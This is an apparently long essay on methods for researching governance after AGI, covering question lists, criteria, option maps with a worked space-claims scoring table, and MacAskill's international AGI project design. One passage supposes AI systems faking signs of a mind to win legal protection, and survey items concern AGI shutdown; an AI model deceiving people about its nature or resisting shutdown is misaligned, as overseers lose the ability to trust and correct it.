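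One of MacAskill's theoretical questions is an unusually honest example of asking what would change a decision, because the answer could give people a reason to abandon the work his essay recommends. He describes three ways in which humanity, if it survives, might reach a near-best future. Most people might come to hold the correct moral and factual views and act on them. A minority might do so and get most of what they want by trading with everyone else. Or such futures might be so easy to reach that hardly anyone needs the correct views. If any of these is very likely, he says, little is at stake in trying to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

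His questions about space include whether everyone should get an equal share, whether digital people and future generations count, and how many star systems to leave as nature reserves. He has no good answers, but he says that without any, whoever grabs the resources first will probably keep them. Stating this default shows the reader the likely consequence of leaving the questions unanswered.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, went much further and turned its questions into requirements. For its *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a steering committee wrote 22 questions and collected the views of 55 experts and prominent figures from interviews, written replies and statements already online. For *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the project ran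 a survey for about six weeks at the end of 2023. Respondents rated 41 possible requirements and five models of global governance, and they could return to read each other's comments and change their answers until the survey closed. In all, 229 people answered at least one question.

The questions narrowed between the two studies. The committee first asked what options existed for governing AGI and what risks might come from trying. In the survey, four of the six questions about requirements presupposed a UN agency, but only 47 per cent of respondents rated the effectiveness of a model led by such an agency as high or very high. One respondent complained that a set of proposals rested on "very strong institutional thinking".

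The 41 requirements also omit the question of whether AGIs should have rights, although the experts had disagreed sharply about it and nobody had answered it since. None of the requirements concerns what people might owe an AGI.

The ratings also don't show which requirements are good. Sixty per cent of respondents gave top marks to respecting Asimov's three laws of robotics, although one respondent pointed out that the laws are a plot device whose failings Asimov repeatedly mocked. Only 29 per cent gave top marks to a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability", but the summary of recommendations includes it without its score. The summary introduces its entries as possible rules to consider, but anyone who reads only the list for developers will see an instruction to give AGI this capability.

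The survey's five governance models also received similar scores, between 41 and 51 per cent, although one would put the most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres and another would let AGI emerge from many developers with no owner. Respondents rated the models separately from the requirements, so the results do not show which model would meet which requirement. That comparison would have been more useful to a government than either set of scores.

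### Rewriting a loaded question

A writer who puts the question "Which rights should AIs have?" on a draft list is assuming that AIs should have some. The Millennium Project asked more openly whether future AGIs should be assigned rights, and the replies reveal further assumptions.

Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, treated rights as part of a social contract that AIs could join once they were autonomous enough to choose to. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would refuse rights unless people learn enough about sentience to attribute it to machines with confidence. Juan Del Ser of Tecnalia, a Spanish research centre, would treat an AGI as an owned asset, but wanted it to have obligations. An anonymous expert from the Russian Academy of Science called rights inevitable because narrow AI already has the right to decide on credit. Across these answers, the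 word "rights" covered membership of society, protection from harm, ownership and authority to decide. Paul Werbos, formerly of the US National Science Foundation, asked whether AGIs should instead be persuaded to give rights to humans, which exposes the assumption that humans will be the ones granting them.

MacAskill's wording, "what rights, if any, AIs should have", avoids the most obvious problem, which is assuming that AIs should have rights. But it still groups all AIs together, though a chatbot and a copy of a human brain may need different rules. It also covers only rights, though a legal duty on companies might protect a system just as well. A more open version would be "What protections, powers or duties, if any, should the law attach to which AI systems, and for whose benefit?"

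That is too broad for anyone to research, but it breaks down into questions that a parliament could use.

| Question | Kind | Needed before |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that this type of system can be harmed, and by what? | Mostly factual | Companies run it in large numbers |
| If nobody can tell, how much cost should people accept to avoid harming it? | Value | Companies run it in large numbers |
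| Would a duty on the company protect it as well as a right of its own? | Mostly factual | A vote on AI rights or on banning them |
| If it cannot be harmed, is there another reason to let it own property, as companies do? | Both | A vote on AI property |
| Would owning property make it harder for people to control? | Factual | A vote on AI property |
| Who should decide all this, and how easily may they change their minds? | Value | Any law that is hard to repeal |

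A reader can work through the table and conclude that no AI system should have any rights, or that some should have many. But the table's questions assume that existing states will make the rules, and the author should say so above the table.

### Deriving criteria from what is new

Criteria are hard to write mainly because people judge arrangements by different values. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for criteria that people with very different politics could accept. They ask how superintelligence should change the priorities people already have, rather than arguing for one moral standard or working out what each of several standards implies.

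Let X be the weight that someone now gives to a goal such as economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The paper's aim is to find f<sub>Y</sub>(X), the weight that the same person should give to the goal in those circumstances. In the simplest case, the function adds the same amount for everybody. A socialist who puts equality at 8 on a ten-point scale would move to 9, and a libertarian who puts it at 2 would move to 3. They would still disagree, but both would have moved in the same direction. The paper's term for this is a "vector field" approach. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space, like the arrows on a wind map, and each arrow shows which way to go from that point but gives no endpoint.

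The function can also be more complicated. For example, some kinds of economic inequality might stop mattering while others become more important, so that people have to think about equality differently. But the method needs some pattern across ideologies. If superintelligence had a different implication for each one, f would be just a lookup table, and analysts would have to return to considering moral standards one at a time. The method also excludes advice that would be bad if everyone followed it. If superintelligence gave two countries more reason to attack each other, "attack each other more" would be a pattern, but neither country would want it as a general rule.

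Bostrom and colleagues arrive at 12 criteria. One of them starts from the enormous wealth that superintelligence could create. They consider paying every person alive $40,000 a year from 5 per cent of world output. For 7.6 billion people this comes to about $304 trillion a year, so output would have to reach roughly $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level depending on the measure. That takes about six doublings, or 210 years at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence.

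Wealth on this scale changes which differences in generosity matter. A poor state that gives 0.1 per cent of its output in foreign aid achieves little more than one that gives nothing. For an extremely rich state, 0.1 per cent could be enough to give everyone in the world an excellent life, and giving 10 per cent instead might make little difference. Similarly, a ruler who cares only slightly about animals will restrict factory farming if her country is rich enough, but one who does not care at all never will. The most important thing is therefore to keep generosity from falling to zero. The term for this is epsilon-magnanimity, after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity.

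The epsilon-magnanimity criterion covers only values that few people oppose for reasons other than cost. Feeding everyone qualifies, but protecting digital minds may not, since some people fear that it would make AI harder to control, and that objection does not go away as the world gets richer. The criterion may therefore give no guidance on one of the most disputed questions about life after AGI.

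Another criterion is speed. If treaties are too slow for an intelligence explosion, governing institutions need to be able to decide and act quickly. This criterion can easily become a recommendation for a world body with emergency powers, and Bostrom and colleagues come close to recommending one when they suggest that it may be desirable to be able to impose global arrangements far faster than treaties allow. Their final wording adds an alternative, the ability to slow AI development until slower institutions can keep up. The criterion then requires only that decisions keep pace with events. Either a powerful central authority or an agreement to build AI more slowly could meet it.

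Both derivations indicate which direction to move in but not how far, so a government that already gives some aid and can pass emergency laws cannot tell from them whether it has done enough. The paper does not claim that its criteria are complete, and it leaves concrete proposals to later research, which it suggests would have to fit the resources and political limits of particular actors.

### Viatopia and its critics

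MacAskill instead describes an intermediate goal in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He uses the term "viatopia" for a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody can describe that future yet. He compares it to high ground that people lost in the wilderness might climb to before they know where to go.

He contrasts this with utopianism, working out an ideal end state and aiming for it. He argues that every generation has included people who were confident they understood the perfect society, and that they were wrong in ways their descendants found obvious. He also rejects the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. If superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, people will need a way to choose between them.

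MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might need, which he calls provisional, borrows from John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that a society's equivalents could include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society steer, such as keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, arranging debate so that better arguments win over time, and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures.

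A footnote in the discussion version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill 2026) defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching it and a 40 per cent chance of ending up with nothing has an expected value of 60 and qualifies, while a society certain to reach 45 does not.

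For people who think value can't be quantified this way, MacAskill offers another definition that requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The 60–40 gamble doesn't meet this second definition. Two people could therefore both aim for viatopia and disagree about whether to accept a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

Commenters on the essay ask whether the idea guides action. MacAskill's example is the choice between speeding AI up, to cure diseases and create abundance, and slowing it down, to gain wisdom and security. He says protopianism cannot settle this choice. His list cannot settle it alone either, because it contains both abundance and low risk. The list helps more when only one of the choices is reversible, because it includes keeping many futures possible. A society that goes slowly can still get rich later,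 whereas one that loses control of its AI may never regain it. But the list omits a drawback of going slowly. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who care about their own survival, or their family's, may want superintelligence soon enough to save them.

A commenter, Simon, asked where viatopian and protopian advice would differ in practice. Space is probably the best example. Nobody needs to decide this year who owns distant stars, so a protopian would leave the question alone, whereas MacAskill wants restrictions on claims before anyone can make them.

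David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The essay's partial answer is that it is often easier to know what is useful than what is ultimately good. A teenager with no idea what to do in life, for example, can still see that a good education will help. The comparison is weaker for a whole society, because technology and stability are just as useful to a tyrant. Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill does worry about this, and preventing autocracy after AGI is the first action he discusses in *How to Make the Future Better*. But a reader who used the provisional list as a checklist could still approve of a prosperous and peaceful dictatorship that encouraged philosophical debate.

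The list also contains part of a blueprint, the condition that better arguments win. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A society that arranges for the better ones to win needs a judge or a procedure, and choosing one is a constitutional decision. He thinks meeting the condition would take a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophical questions, with a result so convincing that everyone accepted it. The condition also assumes that people should keep their values open to argument, which someone who believes God has already revealed the right values might well reject. Together with the demand for stability, it describes a durable deliberative society. Many people would want that, but it is a more specific goal than high ground in a wilderness.

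Tristan Katz objected that the question in the essay's title, what society to aim for after superintelligence, takes the arrival of superintelligence for granted. He thought the priority should be to delay it until people can make it safe.

One exchange shows how criteria can help improve a specific proposal. Simon proposed that competitive markets, with taxes on harmful side effects and rules against monopoly, might be a viatopia, because in economic theory markets without failures maximise social welfare. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that the theory shows only that such markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, which could be true of a world where billions of people are still poor. Simon agreed that the design had to include redistribution.

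### How to recognise a bad list or a bad criterion

A list of open problems has no priorities if its questions could be shuffled without losing anything. In the Millennium Project's list of 22 questions, one about how quantum computing would affect the control of AGI comes just before one about how to prevent an arms race that could end in war. The list gives a funder with money for one project no basis for choosing. An author can set priorities by marking the two or three questions whose answers would change the earliest decisions.

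A useful way to test a criterion is to look for someone who holds the opposite view. In the Millennium Project's survey, 56 per cent gave top marks to a UN agency "agile enough to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI". Nobody wants an agency that is slow to adapt, so the criterion excludes nothing. Bostrom and colleagues' call for wisdom has the same problem, and they admit that wisdom is difficult to measure. One survey respondent, who thought "safety" meant too little, showed how to fix this vagueness by proposing to start with specific red lines, such as self-replication and advice to terrorists on designing bioweapons.

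A criterion has force only if at least one realistic arrangement fails it. Bostrom and colleagues say that everyone exposed to the risks of superintelligence should get some share of the benefits, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. A rule that lets whoever reaches an asteroid first keep all the profits fails this criterion, and a mining company might well object to the criterion for that reason.

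The opposite fault is a criterion that only one design can meet. Such a criterion usually names an institution. The survey's requirements, for example, included UN software inside every AGI and compliance with a UN convention. The author can usually repair such a criterion by asking what the institution is for. If the software is meant to let outsiders detect a violation before it does serious harm, national inspectors or independent auditors might be able to do that too.

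It is harder to spot a criterion that only one kind of arrangement can meet when the criterion names no institution. Bostrom and colleagues want someone to be able to stabilise the world if a failure to cooperate would otherwise end in catastrophe. They mention doing this through a single world authority, intensive global surveillance and strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. A reader who finds all of these unacceptable will suspect that the criterion can only be met by a highly centralised order. Before publishing a criterion, an author should be able to describe two very different arrangements that would satisfy it.

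Conflicts between criteria are often unavoidable. In the survey, 66 per cent gave the top rating to a rule that an AGI cannot switch itself off, and 65 per cent gave it to proof that the AGI would shut down automatically if it broke the rules. Engineers could perhaps satisfy both with a separate shutdown mechanism, but if not, they can't tell from the scores which criterion should take priority.

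Other conflicts have no technical solution. Bostrom and colleagues show that once digital people can copy themselves, a society must deny some people an equal vote, restrict copying, or let whoever pays for the most copies win elections. They suggest, among other options, splitting a voter's vote with each new being the voter creates, so that each family line keeps the same total. This protects slow-growing families but gives each new copy half a vote or less.

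An author listing criteria should say which ones conflict, which are absolute minimums, and who has the authority to choose between the rest. Otherwise anyone can defend a favourite design by citing the criteria it meets and ignoring the others. The author does not have to settle the conflicts in the list, and weighing the criteria is easier once there are specific options to compare.

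## Building an option map

An option map lists the options for one decision and shows how each would do on the decision-maker's criteria. For example, a government might want a rule on space that stops any country from gaining permanent dominance and that the major powers would sign. It can't use these criteria to choose a rule until someone lists the possible rules and works out how each would do on both.

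### The procedure

As with a list of questions, the author first defines the decision to be made, such as what rule states should adopt for missions that leave the Solar System. In the *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, a guide to comparing options through interviews, Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025) ask for an aim that people on every side would accept as unbiased.

Next the author collects options from published work and from people who would gain or lose from the decision. Doing nothing and waiting are easy to forget, but a map without them makes reform look unavoidable. Doing nothing means keeping the present law and accepting whatever follows, which might be that the first company able to launch a probe does so. Waiting means committing to decide on a stated date or after a stated event, and it usually needs a temporary rule.

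A map with 20 options would overwhelm most readers. Coburn and colleagues suggest using about six at most when non-specialists will judge them, and choosing them to cover the full range of what people propose. As a final check, they recommend asking what the most obvious excluded option is.

The author then describes each option in equal detail by answering the same questions: who decides, what the rule forbids, how anyone would detect a breach, what would happen after one, and how people could change the rule later. If the author can answer all of these for one option and only two for another, the second needs more work before the two can be usefully compared.

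The description of each option should include the option's assumptions. A ban on missions without broad consent assumes someone can detect a launch and either stop it or punish those responsible. A registry of claims assumes settlers several light years away will respect a list kept on Earth. Dividing everything into fixed shares assumes people can say now who should hold a share, although most of the beings who might live out there don't exist yet.

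Finally, the author assesses every option against several criteria and reports where the ranking depends on values and where it depends on facts, such as whether anyone could enforce a launch ban.

### Cartography of pathways

Climate researchers have tried this on a large scale. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) ask how a scientific assessment can be useful to governments without telling them what to do. They reject the common answer that politicians should choose the goals and scientists should find the best means. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they argue that people often discover what they think of a goal only when they see what achieving it would involve.

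Their example starts with the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, through a carbon tax and subsidies for renewable energy. Suppose this leads energy companies to burn plant matter on a huge scale. The air gets cleaner, and countries may have more secure energy supplies. But growing the plants takes land, and the change in land use releases greenhouse gases, which works against the goal. Food prices may rise too. Food security then becomes a goal, though it wasn't one at the start, and people may reasonably ask whether 2°C is still the right target. *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a summary from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK), gives the general advice that people should re-examine the goal as well as the means if an option would have strong adverse effects.

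An assessment of this kind has three stages. First, researchers and the people affected define the problem together, and explore several definitions if they can't agree on one. The researchers then trace the consequences of different courses of action and publish them as alternative pathways, each made up of goals and the means of reaching them. Politicians choose between the pathways after a public debate in which the researchers take no side. Once a policy is in force, researchers check its effects and use the results in the next assessment.

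Edenhofer and Kowarsch believe research can say something reliable even about disputed values, but they don't think it should just name the best pathway. They argue that nobody can identify the best one before exploring the others, and that uncertainty about problems this large makes a firm verdict practically impossible anyway. They also want to stop politicians from claiming that science left them no choice. Scientists can still reach a consensus, but only on whether the statements about each pathway are sound.

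The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has partly followed this approach. Its 2014 report on cutting emissions compared several levels of ambition without recommending one, and a 2011 report set out rival accounts of the future of bioenergy. This work is slow and expensive, and Edenhofer and Kowarsch think academics may need extra incentives to do it. They also expect many governments to dislike having their policies evaluated. Even when the mapping is careful, readers may treat one option as the default, as later happened with some climate scenarios.

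Research on the post-AGI order can copy only part of this. Nobody has yet governed a society with digital minds, so there are no results to check. But authors can already revise their goals after working out an option's likely consequences. For example, a registry of claims on distant stars would reward whoever launched first. An author might conclude that this would start a race between countries, and then add the risk of conflict to the criteria.

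### Multicriteria mapping

Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher long based at the University of Sussex, makes a more general argument for maps. He thinks expert advice should be plural and conditional, giving several answers and the assumptions under which each holds, and that governments are wrong to want a single definitive answer. In *Risky advice*, he suggests accepting that experts interpret evidence differently and focusing on documenting why. He says governments could still make concrete decisions, possibly more efficiently.

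That last claim is doubtful, since a minister who wants to do nothing could cite the disagreement as a reason for delay. According to Food Governance's *Keep it complex* (2015), Stirling accepts that people can manipulate plural advice too, but thinks such advice makes the political pressure easier to see.

Multicriteria mapping is a method for producing this kind of advice. The STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping* dates it to 1997, when industry, government, academics and campaign groups worked together on the dispute over genetically modified food. It is usually done through an interview of about two to three hours.

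All participants score the same few core options, with the same definitions. A participant who thinks a definition is wrong can't change it, because her scores would no longer be comparable with other people's, but she can add her own version as an extra option or propose a new one. She also chooses her own criteria, usually starting with three or four, and has to apply each one to every option. Otherwise she could favour an option by not scoring it on a criterion where it does badly.

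She gives each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion and explains both. The two scores may differ because information is missing, because the result depends on circumstances (a policy might work only in a growing economy), or because it depends on an assumption that reasonable people disagree about. Coburn and colleagues consider the explanations at least as important as the numbers.

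Then she gives each criterion a weight, which should express how much the difference between the worst and best options on that criterion matters. People can easily weight criteria by general importance instead. Most would say that health matters more than money, but the choice may be between a tiny improvement in health and an enormous saving.

The software rescales the scores so that the worst score on each criterion becomes 0 and the best becomes 1:

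s = (P − worst) / (best − worst)

Here P is the participant's score. The software multiplies each rescaled score by its criterion's weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds up the results. It does this once for the pessimistic scores and once for the optimistic ones, so every option gets a range.

The method lets participants refuse certain trade-offs by declaring a principle that rules out any option that breaks it, however well the option does otherwise. Someone could hold, for example, that no profit justifies creating a mind that suffers. Many economists regard such absolute judgements as irrational. Coburn and colleagues disagree, and compare them to the order of words in a dictionary, which puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. They consider this a perfectly rational way to order things.

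At the end, the researchers group participants with similar views and show how the rankings differ between groups. Coburn and colleagues warn against using the method just to produce one final ranking. There is little evidence here of how well the method works in practice. CREW, Scotland's centre of expertise for waters, compared decision methods and praised the manual for setting out its underlying values clearly, but that doesn't show that governments make better decisions after using it.

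### An example: claims beyond the Solar System

Three options for missions beyond the Solar System show how a ranking can depend on values. The first forbids any mission without broad consent, much like the temporary halt that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest. The second lets whoever reaches a star system first claim it by entering it in a registry. The third fixes everyone's share in advance.

The scores in the table are invented and run from 0 to 10. The consent rule scores well on reversibility because states can permit a mission later, but nobody can recall settlers who have already left. The registry is the most feasible because it requires the least from powerful states. Fixed shares are the fairest, but every state would have to agree on the shares. The last three columns give the totals under different sets of weights, each listed in the order reversibility, fairness, feasibility.

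| Option | Reversibility | Fairness | Feasibility | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.8 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missions without broad consent | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| First-come claims with a registry | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Shares fixed in advance | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

Each option wins once, although the scores never change. An author who published only the first set of totals would be recommending the consent rule, and the arithmetic would make her priorities look like a finding. (Rescaling the scores as the Sussex software does changes the totals, but not the order of the options under any of these weights.)

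Printing all three sets of totals could also mislead readers, by suggesting that the options are equally strong. With equal weights, the consent rule scores 6.3, fixed shares 5.0 and the registry 4.3. If the other two criteria split the remaining weight evenly, the registry wins only when feasibility has more than about 56 per cent of the total weight, and fixed shares win only when fairness has more than 60 per cent. Across all possible combinations of weights, the consent rule comes first in about 62 per cent of cases, the registry in 20 per cent and fixed shares in 18 per cent. A reader who accepts the scores therefore needs fairly one-sided priorities to reject the consent rule. The 62 per cent doesn't predict how many people would choose that rule, because nobody knows what weights they would give.

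She may not accept the scores. The consent rule scored 4 for feasibility, but the right score might be 2 if a small probe could leave unnoticed, or 7 if telescopes would spot every launch and states would act on it. With 0.7 of the weight on feasibility, the consent rule's total could be anywhere from 3.5 to 7.0, against 6.4 for the registry. Her choice between them now depends partly on how reliably launches can be detected, which is a factual question engineers could study.

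Another reader might believe on principle that no generation may divide up space in a way that later ones can't undo. Given the table's scores, she would probably rule out the registry before weighing any trade-offs. The table also omits the option of doing nothing, so it would need at least one more row before publication.

### Three published maps

The blog post *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, sorts approaches by their aim. Preventive governance aims to stop anyone from creating digital minds. Protective governance aims to guard the basic interests of those that exist, such as avoiding pointless suffering. Integrative governance gives them a place in society, perhaps with rights to own property, sign contracts or vote.

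The author discusses the motivations, tools and problems of each approach, so readers can compare them point by point. Many of the problems come from incentives. If the law penalises companies for building systems that show signs of a mind, companies have a reason to hide the signs, or to remove them while leaving in place whatever matters morally. If the law protects systems that show the signs, AI systems that would benefit have a reason to fake them. Better tests could prevent faking, but AI systems might then acquire the real features, and there could be more minds entitled to protection than anyone has the resources to protect. Integration can have all of these problems and adds others, such as minds that multiply to win votes.

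The post's best argument is that protecting digital minds from mistreatment may not be enough. Today's leading models already have abilities that would give them a wide range of interests if they mattered morally at all. The first digital minds might therefore deserve much more than protection, and a society that had planned only for that would be unprepared.

In a footnote, the author admits that the list leaves out self-governance by digital minds and policies that encourage people to create more of them. In support of the second, a commenter argued that preventing digital minds may waste something valuable if they are at least as likely to have good experiences as bad ones. The problems listed for prevention don't include this one. The post also leaves out the option of doing nothing and mostly postpones weighing the approaches. A reader who only counted problems might choose prevention,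 because the other approaches share its problems and add more, but the number of problems doesn't show how serious they are.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026) covers more ground, with five clusters of hopeful futures:

- AI creates so much wealth, and makes bargaining so cheap, that cooperation pays better than conflict.
- Communities live by their own values, and anyone may leave.
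- People keep their options open until they know more, as in MacAskill's viatopia.
- Humanity accepts a limited part of the universe in a deal with far more powerful AI systems.
- AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

The author lists assumptions and gaps for each cluster. The deal with AI systems, for example, generally assumes that humans have something to bargain with. The author also points out that the clusters are not rival options. One society could have both the first, which explains why people might cooperate, and the second, which sets rules for living together.

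The post is more useful to someone who has to choose when it explains why people prefer different visions. People who mainly fear catastrophic misuse of AI tend to accept more concentrated power, while people who mainly fear permanent domination want power spread out, even if this means some disorder. Those who expect attack to be easier than defence may reluctantly favour a single authority. Those who think a capable enough reasoner could discover moral truth are more willing to let one AI look for it. Two readers who disagree about the visions may learn more by discussing these beliefs.

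The author prefers the future in which communities differ and people can leave, but says so only in an appendix, along with what would change the author's mind. The author resembles Lindblom's thoughtful partisan in this respect. It is hard to tell whether the preference affected the map. The author lists five problems for the preferred cluster and eight for letting AI work out what people want, an approach the author argues against in the appendix. Keeping options open has only two listed problems because other writers have already covered its difficulties, as the author explains in a footnote. A reader who misses the footnote might think keeping options open is the safest choice.

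The map omits futures in which humanity hands over to AI successors, because people dispute whether such futures are good at all. The author acknowledges drawing almost entirely on AI safety, analytic philosophy and two overlapping communities, rationalism and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources).

The post includes an option missing from the space table, "Stratified Utopia", which would divide the universe by distance. People who care about family, parties and sacred places mostly want resources near Earth, while those who want to create as much value as possible care more about distant galaxies. Each side could therefore get about 99 per cent of what it wants. The option would need its own fairness score, because the shares could differ enormously in size and still satisfy everyone. But it would work only if people's values stay different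 and no single set of values controls the division.

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, maps research by dividing it into work on understanding the problem, work on who could act and with what tools, and work that recommends something. A reader who doubts a proposal to pause AI development, for example, can look up which companies, governments or chip suppliers might bring about a pause, and what view of the risks the proposal relies on.

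The author estimates that the review captures at best about 70 per cent of the research on many of its questions, and says that it will go out of date. It also has more material on problems than on concrete proposals. When the author found little or no research on an actor or a tool, the entry stays in the list without a source, so readers can see the gap. This practice is worth copying, because most reviews leave out options that nobody has studied.

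None of these three maps scores its options against shared criteria, so readers must make their own comparisons. Nick Bostrom has compared models for governing AGI more directly.

### Whether a map can be neutral

In the space example, the consent rule scores 6.3 and the registry 4.3 when the three criteria have equal weights. Suppose the author now splits feasibility into cost, political acceptance and ease of enforcement, and gives each option its old feasibility score on all three. With equal weights on the five criteria, the registry wins by 5.8 to 5.4, only because the author divided one criterion into three.

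Many people doubt that any option map is neutral, because someone has to choose the options, categories and scores, and those choices can amount to a recommendation. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

Having several people map the same decision can expose some of the choices that each makes without noticing. For example, a lawyer who favours property rights in space and a philosopher who opposes them could each draw up a map and then compare the two. But the field is so small that all the mapmakers may leave out the same things, and it is hard to find money for a second map of one question when most questions haven't been mapped at all.

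Authors can also publish their scores. Coburn and colleagues want researchers to share their options, scores, weights and other data as far as possible, so that a reader who disagrees with a 4 can replace it with a 7 and see what changes. Publishing helps less with omitted options, because a reader can't correct the score of an option she has never heard of. Participants may also adjust their scores to make a favourite win. Under the manual, interviewers should not prevent this, but should ask for reasons and record any suspicions separately afterwards, and the analyst then has to decide how to interpret those suspicions.

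A more ambitious remedy is to let affected groups add options. Multicriteria mapping allows this in every interview, and in larger projects a panel of people with different views can advise on the core options. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also want stakeholders to help select the pathways, because researchers alone overlook goals that matter to other people. But an option added by one participant can't be included in the overall comparison, because the others haven't scored it. Some of those with the most at stake also can't participate. Future generations don't exist yet, and nobody knows which AI systems, if any, could speak for digital minds. Someone would have to represent them, and whoever chose the representatives would influence the result.

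These remedies make the author's choices easier to find and reverse, though they don't make a map neutral. Someone who recommends a blueprint also chooses between options, but doesn't have to show the rejected ones. So the objection gives mapmakers good reason to state their own views, but much less reason to stop making maps.

### Signs of a bad map

The easiest fault to notice in an option map is a large difference in detail between options. If the consent rule is described with voting thresholds, an inspection agency and a scale of penalties, while the registry gets one sentence, readers can't compare them fairly. The extra detail can help or hurt an option, because it makes the option look serious but also gives critics more to attack. An author who knows much more about one option can move the extra material to an appendix.

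Descriptions of equal length can still include a strawman, such as calling the registry a free-for-all for billionaires or the consent rule a plan to keep humanity on Earth forever. Before publishing, the author can ask a supporter of each option whether they would accept its description as their own view.

Missing options are harder to notice, but readers can find some by looking for what all the listed options have in common. For example, every rule in the space table would allow people to settle other stars under some conditions, so the table has no option for a reader who wants a permanent ban. Readers should also be suspicious of a map with two extreme options and one moderate one, since many people will pick the middle without asking what else the author could have included.

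False balance is the opposite problem, and authors who try hard to be fair are especially likely to create it. They should describe every option with equal care, even though some options deserve less favourable assessments than others. For example, if a policy on digital minds depends on a reliable test for consciousness and nobody has one, the author should say so next to that policy and lower its feasibility score.

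## Writing a blueprint that can be replaced

A researcher who recommends one design can still make it easier to replace with a better one. In the decision rule for publishing, h was the chance that today's blueprint displaces a later one. Three recent designs for the period around AGI are meant to lower h in different ways. MacAskill has drafted a treaty with an expiry date. Nick Bostrom describes a way of owning AI companies and offers it for comparison with other models. MacAskill has also sketched a convention that would set only when and how governments meet, and leave the answers to them.

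### Intelsat for AGI

Under MacAskill's treaty, a group of mostly democratic countries would build AGI together. He models it on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the membership, the voting shares and a plain-English draft of the treaty.

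Most proposals on this scale are very general. MacAskill expects to be wrong about many of the specifics, but thinks including them makes his reasoning easier to criticise and shows whether such a project could work at all. He also wants a good version to exist in case some event suddenly changes political sentiment and leaders move fast.

He first compares an international project with an American government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the UN. For example, an international project would constrain any one country's power better than an American one, but it would be more bureaucratic and might fall behind competitors. He tentatively prefers the international project. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum copy of the same note, MacAskill (2026) says he has become more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks an intelligence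 explosion driven by software alone may be milder than he expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to solve alignment.

The design starts from five criteria, in roughly descending order of importance. The project should be politically feasible, and it should have at least a short monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. No single country should control superintelligence. Countries outside the project should gain from it, which gives them less reason to steal the technology or race. Where possible, the project should also avoid locking in major decisions. MacAskill thinks most of the benefit comes from the monopoly and from keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship, so a reader who finds a better way to achieve those two things can drop the rest of the design.

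The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries could join by buying equity, and the founders would encourage China to do so. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Countries that stayed out but also stopped training would be "in good standing" and would get access to AI services, trade in AI products and some equity. The rest would lose all AI-related trade.

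Nearly every provision comes with a reason. Taiwan, for instance, is not a founder because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. Someone who is sure that China will refuse can add Taiwan without changing anything else.

The note also explains when the design might be useful. The United States would get help with the costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips, and other countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if it went ahead alone. These threats would be more effective if American leaders expected an intelligence explosion. MacAskill thinks they probably won't expect one, so by his own account the design suits a less likely situation.

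### What the arithmetic exposes

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would receive 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals who buy shares would get no vote. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

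The United States could hold two-thirds of the votes with only 52 per cent of the equity, because shares bought by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought all the shares on sale, only 77 of the 100 points of equity would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 of those, or 67.5 per cent. It would reach two-thirds alone once non-voting buyers held 22 points.

The United States might even start with more than two-thirds of the votes, because the project would sell the 23 points in stages. If unsold shares don't count, it would have 67.5 per cent on the first day and keep at least two-thirds until other countries had bought more than one point.

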